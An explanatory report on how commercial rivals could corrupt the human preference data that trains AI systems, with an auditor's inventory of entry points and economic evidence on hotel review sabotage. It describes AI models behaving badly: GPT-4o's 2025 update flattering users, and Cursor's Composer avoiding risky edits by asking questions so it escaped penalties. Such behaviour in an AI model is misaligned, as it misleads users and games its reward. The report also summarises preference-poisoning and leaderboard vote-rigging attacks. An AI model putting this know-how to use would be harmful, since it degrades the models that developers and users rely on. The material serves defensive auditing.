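# How commercial rivalry could corrupt the human feedback that trains AI systems

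## How human feedback trains AI systems and what spoiling it means

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. Most of these judgements are comparisons, in which a person reads a question and two answers, then clicks on the better one.

Suppose the question is what 350 degrees Fahrenheit is in Celsius, for baking a cake. Answer A is 177 degrees, which is correct, and answer B is 250, which would burn the cake. The person knows B is wrong but chooses it because a competing chatbot company is paying them to. The developer's database records the question, the two answers and the choice of B, but not the reason for it. Some weeks later, the developer trains the chatbot on this record and thousands of others, and this one makes the chatbot very slightly more likely to give answers like B.

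A single row of feedback data has almost no effect on an AI system. A competitor would have to buy many rows to make a difference, and it is far from clear that this would be worth the money. Hotels and online sellers have long faced a similar temptation to manipulate customer reviews, and economists have measured how they respond. Applying that evidence to AI training requires some understanding of how reviews affect businesses and how feedback affects AI systems.

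### From one click to a changed model

The click is a preference label, one judgement that answer A is better than answer B, and a collection of such labels is preference data. Many of the people who supply it are annotators, whom developers pay, often through an outside firm. Developers also collect feedback from ordinary users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition November 2026) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two answers side by side and asked the user to choose. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also collect user feedback. Some companies train on these clicks and others use them only to compare finished models, so a false click from a user may not affect training.

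*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that developers need the labels because, after its first stage of training, a language model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased ones. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one, even when they could not have written either.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second model that predicts from the labels which answers people will prefer. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the labels:

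P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

Suppose the reward model currently scores answer A to the cake question at 2 and answer B at 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label pushes on the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. An honest label for A therefore widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a false label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73, nearly three times as much. The saboteur needs no special skill to get this effect, because the formula gives the most weight to labels that contradict the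 current scores.

The effect levels off as labels accumulate. If 100 people compare this pair and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If ten of the 73 switch to B, the gap falls by nearly half, to the logarithm of 63/37, or about 0.53. In real training, a pair seldom gets a hundred labels, and a false label about one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers that nobody compared. Experiments are needed to measure how many false labels it takes to do harm in practice, and their results vary widely.

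Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard against it produces answers that score well without being good. Annotators never see most of the answers that the reward model scores, but their labels, whether true or false, still influence those answers.

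Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It trains the chatbot to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, each score r gives way to

β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the frozen copy)

where the constant β governs how far the new model may move from the old. Lambert points out that the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round, so a false label gets the same extra pull as before. Switching from RLHF to DPO does not protect a developer from bad labels. It also removes a convenient place to look for them, since there is no separate reward model to test before the chatbot changes.

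Other AI models now supply many of the preference labels used in training, and academic work finds that these perform about as well as human ones. According to Lambert, leading developers still treat their human preference data as an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models. A rival that tampered with the human labels would therefore not know how much those labels affect the model.

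### How a review site turns ratings into a rank

Review sites use simpler arithmetic to combine customers' one-to-five-star ratings of a product or hotel into a score. If the score is a plain average, five one-star reviews lower a hotel with 40 existing reviews from 4.5 stars to 4.1.

Large sites have moved away from plain averages. Amazon gives more weight to recent reviews and to verified purchases, which are reviews from people who bought the product there. According to a rule quoted in a staff reply on the Amazon Seller Forums, a star rating without a verified purchase doesn't count until the customer adds text, an image or a video. TripAdvisor names the quantity, quality and age of reviews as the most important factors in its popularity ranking of hotels. A hotel can therefore rank above one with a higher rating, as Hospitality Net's *How your TripAdvisor ranking is calculated* notes.

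Unlike a score, a rank depends on how others score. A hotel in fifth place can climb by collecting praise for itself or by lowering the score of the hotel in fourth, and guests reading the list see the same result.

| | Review site | Human feedback for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the judgement | Customers, or people posing as customers | Paid annotators and users of the chatbot |
| Who uses it | Shoppers, and the site that ranks by it | The developer, in training |
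| Who suffers when it is false | The business under review, and shoppers who choose badly | The developer, and users who get worse answers |
| Who can see the damage | Anyone can read the review; lost sales are harder to trace | Only the developer holds the labels; the harm appears later, in the model's answers |

False labels are harder to spot than malicious hotel reviews, which a hotelier can read and complain about the day they appear. A developer has every label on file, but preference data has no ground-truth label to check each judgement against, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes. In the cake example, one answer was plainly wrong, but most comparisons depend on tone, length or emphasis. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied poisoning, the practice of putting false examples into training data to change what a model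 learns. They conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably pick out the false labels, because any one of them might reflect somebody's unusual taste.

A developer who checks only a reward model's accuracy could miss much of the damage done by bad labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly swapped labels in a public set of chatbot comparisons, at rates from zero to 50%, and trained reward models on the altered data. The gap between the models' scores for good and bad answers shrank, but their accuracy at picking the preferred answer did not track that change.

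### Sabotage, self-promotion and honest error

Bad feedback has different causes, which call for different remedies. False feedback here means a review, vote or label that does not report the giver's real judgement and is intended to mislead. It is sabotage if it is meant to harm a competitor, and self-promotion if it is meant to benefit the firm behind it.

Self-promotion is a familiar way to corrupt reviews. Baker (2019), in *Fake TripAdvisor reviews push 'world's best' hotels up the rankings*, reported for the British consumer organisation Which? that some of TripAdvisor's highest-ranked hotels had reached the top with the help of fake reviews. An AI developer could similarly vote for its own model on a voting leaderboard, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and their votes determine the rankings.

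A chatbot company has less reason to plant self-promotion in a rival's training data, because it gains nothing from improving the rival's model. A company that sells something else could have more reason to do so. Wu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a recommendation system to favour certain products, and a blender manufacturer might want a chatbot to favour its blenders. They also give an example of an attacker with the opposite aim, a firm in a concentrated market that wants to push down its competitor's product.

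Honest error is a much larger problem than sabotage, or at least a better documented one. Annotators face hard questions outside their expertise, differ from one another in systematic ways, and sometimes have no view at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often produce an answer on the spot because they were asked for one. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, with no sabotage involved. An auditor who finds a strange batch of labels should therefore not start by suspecting a rival.

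Honest feedback can also damage a product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Tests before release missed the problem, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in live trials liked it, and the company went ahead. The clicks were honest reactions, but they still helped push ChatGPT in a direction OpenAI did not want.

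Research on unreliable labels has mostly assumed random mistakes, but *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) stresses that an attacker chooses which comparisons to corrupt. Because a saboteur's labels all push training in the same direction, they don't cancel out as random mistakes partly do. Sabotage also needs different remedies, since clearer instructions help a confused annotator but have no effect on a bribed one, who responds to pay and the risk of getting caught.

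### Making a model worse, or giving it one fault

A saboteur might want to make a rival's model worse in general. The random label swaps in *Aligning to Illusions* suggest what that would look like. When half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information in them, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the length of the answers rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A chatbot trained on such scores would presumably become long-winded before its answers stopped making sense.

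The other aim is to plant one particular fault without changing anything else. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues analyse an attacker who wants the system to learn one chosen behaviour. Their hypothetical examples include commercial competitors as attackers and dangerous health advice as a result. Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a language model. They picked a response that the model would normally choose less than 1% of the time and flipped a small share of the labels. After RLHF on those labels, the model chose that response more than 90% of the time, while the reward model's overall accuracy barely changed.

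On that evidence, a targeted fault looks like the better choice for a saboteur, but both targeted faults and general damage are hard to profit from. A rival profits only if customers notice the damage and the developer does not. Developers tend to notice general damage because they test a new model before release. If it is plainly worse, they can keep the old one, so the sabotage delays them and wastes their data budget. A planted fault may pass those tests, but the rival gains nothing until the fault annoys customers enough that some leave, and by then they are also complaining to the developer. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update after users objected. The rival therefore gains only between the faulty model's release and its repair, unless the harm to the developer's reputation outlasts the fix.

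### What would a rival pay?

Someone who runs or audits a feedback pipeline therefore needs to know whether a competitor could spoil a model's training, how much it would pay to do so, and what would make the attempt unprofitable. The rival's willingness to pay is the most it could spend without expecting to lose money. That amount rises with the number of customers it hopes to win, and falls with the chance that the bad labels get filtered out and with the penalty it would face if somebody traced them back to it.

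Nobody outside the AI companies can observe these quantities directly. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Reviews, by contrast, are public and dated, and each concerns a named business with identifiable competitors. A researcher can count them, compare sites with different rules about who may post, and match changes in ratings to changes in sales. No other kind of false feedback between competing firms can be measured as well.

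A fake hotel review influences its readers directly, while a false label has to survive filtering, dilution among honest labels and the developer's tests before it affects any customer. A developer can also choose its annotators, whereas a review site depends on reviews from strangers. Both differences should make sabotage less worthwhile in AI than in the hotel trade. The privacy of labels works in the saboteur's favor, however, since a hotel can at least read the false reviews about it.

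## Finding where a rival could insert false feedback

To spoil a competitor's model, a company would first have to get false labels into that competitor's training data. It could try to do this through hired annotators or the firms that supply them, ratings that users give inside a product, votes on a public leaderboard, or datasets that the developer downloads or buys. For each route, an auditor should ask who can take part, what identity check they must pass, how much one person can contribute, and whether the data reach training.

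### Hired annotators

Mercor, a company in San Francisco, hires professionals to write and grade training material for AI developers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows one recruit, a former content marketer given the pseudonym Katya. An AI called Melvin interviewed her on camera. A few weeks later she received an offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people were already working on her project. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

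These checks establish who an annotator is, but not whether somebody else is also paying them. A dishonest annotator is limited mostly by how slow the work is. If a task takes three hours, a full-time worker finishes about 13 a week, and in a project with 300 workers, each supplies about a third of 1% of the material. Someone who only clicks on the better of two answers gets through far more items, but a single click matters less than a list of criteria that the developer may use to grade thousands of answers.

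Experts also have well-paid work to lose. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, and an annotator who earns that much would want a large bribe to risk it.

Developers of image generators collect much of their preference data from crowds of less specialised workers. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) write that crowdsourcing platforms mix in comparisons with known answers and keep a trust score for each worker. They study an attack by someone inside such a crowd, but describe the attacker's access to the workforce as a premise, not a verifiable fact.

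### The firms that supply annotators

A rival might find it easier to influence one labelling firm than hundreds of annotators, and the same few firms serve competing developers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of large general-purpose models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, some $400 million over those six months, goes to its contractors. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services.

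The overlap crosses borders. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor wants more Chinese customers and plans to open an office in Asia.

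Sabotage is somewhat harder when a rival and its target share a supplier. Katya's managers referred to the customer only as "the client", so an annotator in her position could take a bribe from one AI company and end up damaging that company's own model. The supplier has even less reason to cooperate, because it depends on a few customers who would leave if they found out.

A data-labeling vendor's incentives could change if one of its customers bought it. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired away its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, Microsoft was backing away and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story. Within a week, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale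 AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was leaving too, although Reuters' sources said OpenAI had decided to pull back months before the deal.

Scale's customers send it proprietary data and prototype products, and they feared that Meta would learn their research plans. Scale's general counsel denied that it would share customers' confidential information with Meta, according to *OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal*, while some of Scale's competitors noticed a rush of interest from developers looking for "neutral" partners. There is no mention of a fear of false labels in this reporting. But a supplier that could leak a customer's plans could also corrupt its data, so developers who left to protect their secrets also protected themselves against that risk.

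A similar tie may be forming in China. UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million, with Alibaba as lead investor and Tencent taking part, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data industry. Both investors develop their own AI models. An auditor should therefore record who owns each supplier and who else buys from it, and check again whenever the supplier raises money.

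### Ratings and choices inside a product

A rival could give false feedback as an ordinary user, without having to be hired. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes users' thumbs ratings of ChatGPT's answers as one of the signals the company uses to train its models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user ratings are one part of the weighted mix of reward signals used in training, which also covers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. Before release, OpenAI also tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings. It therefore used thumbs ratings both to train the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people and to help decide whether to release it. An auditor should list both uses, although a saboteur could influence the second only by being in the test group.

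The episode also suggests how long an obvious fault lasts. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. A rival who had caused a fault this visible would have had less than a week to profit from it. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems, such as excessive flattery, as reasons to block a release.

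OpenAI's account does not mention a cap on how much one user's ratings can count. This matters because Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) planted false facts in a small model using only prompts and ratings that an ordinary user could give.

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, learns from its users much faster. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate how Cursor turns this choice into a reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

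0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to show suggestions that people accept more than a quarter of the time. Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time. If a fraction f of all responses came from saboteurs who always rejected it, the acceptance rate would fall to 0.30 × (1 − f), which reaches 25% when f is one-sixth. Up to that point the model keeps making the suggestion. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but the example shows that a saboteur would need a sizeable share of the responses, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. A person who made 1,000 false choices daily would account for one request in 400,000. Their share would be larger in a programming language that few people use.

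Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fault that appeared without sabotage. The model avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. The same monitoring should reveal false feedback that has a large effect, but probably not feedback that plants a small fault.

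Most developers still relied on fixed datasets or paid labellers when Cursor described Tab's training, but others have since begun training on their users' interactions. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained models on interactions with the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless users opt out. The data include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the suggestions that users accept or modify. GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise customers, so the feedback comes from individual accounts rather than organisations that could lose a contract.

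### Votes on a public leaderboard

Anyone can vote on Arena, a leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Its *FAQ* invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like, but only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a study by researchers who worked with Arena's developers, lists automatic checks that limit voting, including bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and additions such as a CAPTCHA and a login. That study and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) both report simulated attacks in which hundreds or thousands of votes changed a model's rank.

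A false vote can lower a competitor's rank and can also end up in the competitor's training data. LMSYS (2024), which ran the Arena site at the time, planned to publish 20% of its votes periodically and to give developers early access to comparisons involving their own models. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* and dated April 2026, is to share conversations from tests of an unreleased model with its developer to help improve the model. A rating can rest on as few as 1,000 votes, so 20 false votes could make up 2% of the total. However, unreleased models appear under codenames, so a rival may not know which one to vote against.

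*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons and found that four developers held 62.8% of the data and that training on Arena data improved a model's performance. Developers therefore have a reason to train on it, but any one of them might use it only for testing. False votes would then mislead that developer's staff without directly changing its model.

### Shared and purchased datasets

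Developers often obtain preference data from third parties and cannot always verify it in full (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*). With a public dataset, the only check on contributors' identities is whatever the original collector did. A developer who downloads Arena's published votes, for example, relies on Arena's defences against bots. Inserting false feedback into a public dataset is a poor way to target one particular competitor, because every other developer can download the data too, including the saboteur's own employer.

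A rival can target a particular AI developer more easily through private data sales. 虎嗅网 reports that the founder of a profitable AI application asked a friend at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, about technical trends, and the friend advised selling the application's user data instead. Sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task, so a batch of 10,000 behaviour records can cost up to 30 million yuan, or more than $4 million. The buyer knows the seller but may know nothing about the users who generated the records.

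At these prices, buyers have begun to check the data they buy by training models with and without a batch to see whether it helps. They have also blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. This kind of test protects against data that make a model generally worse, but not necessarily against a planted fault.

### How much still depends on people's preferences

False preference labels matter less where a computer can check the answer. A developer can reward a coding model for writing programs that pass their tests, without asking for anyone's opinion. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated programming environments, rather than user feedback, as the main way to train models like Composer. 虎嗅网 reports that developers now want tasks, simulated environments and automatic checkers where they once wanted labels. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which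 designs such environments.

Much of what people ask chatbots to do has no such test. No program can tell whether advertising copy is good, for example, and AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like, as 凤凰网 reports. Human preferences have also become more important in training image generators. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 released since mid-2023 and found that none had reported using RLHF before May 2025, but every one with a public technical report since August 2025 did.

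Outsiders cannot see the mix of feedback a developer uses, but the developer can trace each reward in its own system back to its source. If an automatic test scores a task, false clicks, votes and preference labels cannot affect the reward. When an AI compares two answers in place of a human annotator, the annotator cannot falsify the comparison, but the AI may have learned from human preferences or may follow criteria that a contractor wrote.

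Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so its safety depends on where the scores come from. Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data under their assumptions. But Duan and colleagues successfully attacked image generators by training them with a version of GRPO and a reward model that had learned from poisoned preferences. Knowing that a developer uses GRPO is therefore not enough to rule out this kind of attack.

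People also make mistakes when they write automatic tests. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and a check of 138 of the problems found substantive faults in 59.4% of them. The set was used to evaluate models, and nothing suggests that a rival planted the faults, but they show that bad tests can go unnoticed for a long time. A saboteur who wrote tests for training could exploit this, but would leave better evidence than a dishonest annotator. An auditor can rerun a suspicious test and show that it is wrong, whereas a suspicious preference might be somebody's real opinion.

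### Known incidents

No confirmed case of a company corrupting a competitor's preference data is publicly known. The known incidents had other motives or did other kinds of harm.

The closest case to a rival inserting false feedback involves votes in Arena's ranking of AI models. Someone claimed on an internet forum to have rigged the ranking and won a five-figure sum by betting on which company's model would come first. Arena disputed that the method could have worked. If the story is true, false votes lowered some developers' rankings, but the person responsible was a gambler rather than a rival developer.

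Developers have worked hard to promote their own models on the same site. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had customised to please voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, complaining in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Arena had let a small group of developers test many versions in private and publish only the best, under an undisclosed policy. Arena's current rules allow every developer to test several versions. In both cases the voters gave their real opinions, and the developers gained by choosing what to show them.

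The labelling firm Mercor also suffered a supply-chain attack, in March 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company. The reported damage was a leak of four terabytes of data, not false labels, and 茄子 does not connect the attack with a competitor. 虎嗅网 also reports rumours that suppliers have sold machine-made data with an expert's endorsement. That would be a kind of false feedback, but its purpose would be to overcharge the customer.

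The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that sabotage doesn't happen. Developers keep their labels private, might mistake sabotage for poor work, and would gain little from announcing that someone had tampered with their data. There might also be no confirmed cases because sabotage isn't worth the money.

### An inventory to fill in

The table lists typical answers for each entry point and leaves two columns for the reader's own figures. Suppose a developer trained its latest model on 200,000 labels, including 30,000 thumbs ratings, and the busiest account gave 600 of those ratings. Ratings would make up 15% of all labels, and that account would have supplied 2% of the ratings but 0.3% of all labels. The 2% is the better warning sign if the developer turns ratings into a separate reward signal, as OpenAI did, because the signal's weight in training may have little to do with the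 number of ratings behind it.

| Entry point | Who can take part | Usual identity check | What limits one participant | Do the data reach training? | Share of all labels | Largest share from one participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert annotators | People a labelling firm hires | Interview, background check, monitoring software | Hours of work per task | Yes | ____ | ____ |
| Crowd annotators | People a platform accepts | Varies; test questions check care, not identity | Number of tasks the platform assigns | Yes | ____ | ____ |
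| Labelling firms | The firm, its staff and its owners | Contract; check owners and other customers | Number of suppliers the developer uses | Yes | ____ | ____ |
| Ratings and choices in a product | Users | Usually an account | Rate limits or caps, if any | At some developers | ____ | ____ |
| Voting leaderboard | Anyone | Bot checks, possibly a login | Rate limits | If the developer trains on shared votes | ____ | ____ |
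| Public dataset | Whoever contributed to it | Whatever the original collector did | Rules of the original collector | If the developer uses it | ____ | ____ |
| Purchased user data | The seller and its users | Contract with the seller only | Size of the purchase | Usually | ____ | ____ |
| Automatic tests and grading criteria | Contractors and staff who write them | As for expert annotators | Number of answers each test or list grades | Yes, as rewards | ____ | ____ |

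## Measuring how often businesses attack their rivals' reviews

Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI developer inserting false feedback into a rival's system, so the best evidence of how likely rivals are to try comes from hotels and restaurants. Economists who studied hotels on TripAdvisor estimated that a hotel whose neighbours have strong reasons to attack it receives about six false negative reviews as a result, while a hotel with strong reasons to promote itself gains about seven false positive ones. By TripAdvisor's own count, however, self-promotion is about 25 times as common as sabotage among the fake reviews it catches.

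### Why nobody can simply count the fakes

A good fake review is hard to tell from an honest one. Harshness is weak evidence that a review is fake, because customers who had a terrible stay are especially likely to write about it. Wording helps a little. In 2011 Ott and colleagues paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that genuine reviews described the hotel's layout more specifically. But *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) points out that the paid writers had never visited the hotels. A hotel's own employee knows the layout, and a nearby competitor may know it too.

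In 2004 an error on Amazon's Canadian site exposed the identities of its book reviewers, some of whom were the books' own authors and publishers. The error mostly revealed self-promotion rather than attacks on rivals, and researchers can't rely on such occasional accidents to identify reviewers.

Mayzlin and colleagues tested whether suspicious reviews are more common where somebody would profit from them, without trying to decide whether any particular review was fake. Economists had already used this reasoning to study other kinds of cheating. Duggan and Levitt, for example, looked at sumo matches that mattered a great deal to one of the two wrestlers, and inferred from the pattern of results that wrestlers were throwing matches.

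### Two sites with different rules

The hotel study relies on a difference between two travel sites. Anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, but Expedia, a booking site, accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. To post a fake review of a competitor on Expedia, a hotelier would have had to pay for a room at the competitor's hotel with a credit card, leaving a record of the cardholder's name.

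In October 2011 Mayzlin and colleagues collected TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews of hotels in the 25th to 75th largest American cities. They left out Las Vegas, where many people review a hotel's casino without having stayed the night. Their final sample was 2,931 hotels with reviews on both sites, with an average of 120 on TripAdvisor and 42 on Expedia.

One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. This gap alone doesn't show sabotage, because five-star reviews were also scarcer on TripAdvisor, at 31% against 44% on Expedia, although self-promotion should have made them more common there. TripAdvisor's reviewers seem to have been harsher in general, so the researchers also needed to compare hotels whose rivals had more reason to cheat with hotels whose rivals had less.

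### Which hotels have most to gain

A hotel gains most from damaging a competitor that its own guests might otherwise choose, such as another hotel on the same street. Mayzlin and colleagues counted any hotel within half a kilometre as a neighbour, and 76% of the hotels had at least one. A reader interested in a subject, by contrast, may buy two books about it, so an author who drives readers away from a rival's book could lose sales of their own.

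The neighbour's owner matters as well. A Hampton Inn may belong to the person who runs it or to a company such as Archon Hospitality, which owned 41 of the hotels in the study under several brand names. A fake review helps only one hotel, but exposure can hurt all of the owner's hotels. After an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning badge on the hotel and removed reviews of others in the same group. An owner who runs a single hotel has fewer properties at risk and keeps the profit, while an employee of a large company would gain little from a fake review and could get into trouble for it.

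Belonging to a chain discourages cheating in a similar way, because a scandal at one hotel damages the reputation of others with the same name. The researchers therefore expected the most sabotage from hotels that belonged to no chain and whose owners had no other properties.

### The double comparison

Suppose an isolated hotel has 24% negative reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia, a gap of 9 points. A hotel with a competitor next door has 28% and 17%, a gap of 11 points. Subtracting the Expedia share removes differences in quality, because a dirty room disappoints guests on both sites. Subtracting the isolated hotel's gap then removes the effect of TripAdvisor's reviewers being harsher in general. The remaining 2 points are the extra share of negative reviews that a hotel with a nearby competitor gets on TripAdvisor, where anyone may post.

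The study makes this comparison for all the hotels at once with a regression, a method that estimates how much each factor adds while holding the others fixed. In words, the equation is

share of negative reviews on TripAdvisor − share on Expedia = effects of the hotel's own features + effects of its own brand and owner + effect of having a neighbour + effects of the neighbours' brands and owners + effect of the city + unexplained remainder

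The features include the hotel's star class, age and type of location, and whether it has a restaurant. A second regression looks for self-promotion by using five-star reviews instead of negative ones. Its important terms are the hotel's own brand and owner, since a hotel has no reason to praise its neighbours.

### Six false negatives and seven false positives

In the simplest version of the first regression, having a neighbour within half a kilometre added 1.9 points to the gap in negative reviews. The fuller version separated neighbours by type. Any neighbour added 3.0 points, and an independent one added another 1.7, for a total of 4.7 points compared with no neighbour. A neighbour whose owner had several hotels subtracted 2.5 points.

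The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, so 4.7% is about six fake negative reviews. For self-promotion, being independent adds 2.4 percentage points to the gap in five-star reviews, and having a small owner adds 3.1. Together they add 5.5 points, or about seven fake positive reviews out of 120.

| Situation | Compared with | Extra share of TripAdvisor reviews | Extra reviews out of 120 |
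|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative reviews** | | | |
| Any neighbour (simplest version) | No neighbour | 1.9 points | 2.3 |
| Independent neighbour, small owner | No neighbour | 4.7 points | 5.6 |
| Chain neighbour, small owner | No neighbour | 3.0 points | 3.6 |
| Chain neighbour, owner with several hotels | No neighbour | 0.4 points | 0.5 |
| **Five-star reviews** | | | |
| Independent hotel, small owner | Chain hotel, owner with several hotels | 5.5 points | 6.6 |

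Converting these percentage points into numbers of reviews assumes that the total stays at 120. If the fakes were added to 120 honest reviews instead, raising the negative share by 4.7 points would take about eight fake negative reviews, and raising the five-star share by 5.5 points would take about ten fake five-star reviews. The ratio of sabotage to self-promotion would be about the same.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 1.9 points runs from almost zero to 3.8, or from roughly no extra negative reviews to nearly five. The additional 1.7 points for an independent neighbour is less certain, since a result that large would turn up about 7% of the time if independence made no difference. The effect of the neighbour's owner is the most certain of the three, since a result that large would turn up less than 1% of the time if ownership made no difference.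 On these estimates, a chain hotel whose owner has many properties adds hardly any negative reviews to those of the hotel next door.

### Could travellers' tastes explain the pattern?

The study's conclusions depend on Mayzlin and colleagues' stated assumption that TripAdvisor and Expedia users don't differ in how they feel about a hotel's brand and owner, or about those of the hotels next door. One site's users can still be harsher than the other's. But if TripAdvisor attracted people who especially love independent hotels, those hotels would get extra five-star reviews there even if nobody cheated.

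That explanation is believable for the five-star results but much less so for the negative ones. Some travellers would have to dislike a Fairfield Inn because the Days Inn next door belongs to the person who runs it rather than to a large company, even though guests can seldom tell who owns their own hotel, let alone the one next door. These travellers would also have to be more common on TripAdvisor than on Expedia.

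In the regressions, a hotel's own brand and owner had no significant effect on its negative reviews, as expected, since a hotel has no motive to give itself one-star reviews. Its neighbours' brands and owners also had little effect on its five-star reviews. If the two sites simply attracted people with different tastes in hotels, these factors would probably have shown effects too.

The researchers also ran the regressions without the hotel's features. If hidden differences between hotels were driving a result, adding the measured differences should shrink it. Adding them instead raised the effect of having a neighbour from 1.2 to 1.9 points, and lowered the effect of a neighbour with a large owner only from 3.1 to 2.5. The two self-promotion effects fell by about half. When the researchers allowed for travellers' tastes in each of the ten largest hotel brands, the extra five-star reviews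 of independent hotels dropped from 2.4 points to 0.8 and were no longer statistically significant, while the neighbour results hardly changed.

This study therefore provides stronger evidence for sabotage than for self-promotion, although the estimated amounts are similar. Several checks gave weaker support for sabotage. When Mayzlin and colleagues replaced Expedia with Orbitz, another booking site, the general pattern was the same but some effects were smaller. When they counted only one-star reviews, having any neighbour no longer had a significant effect, though the neighbour's brand and owner still did.

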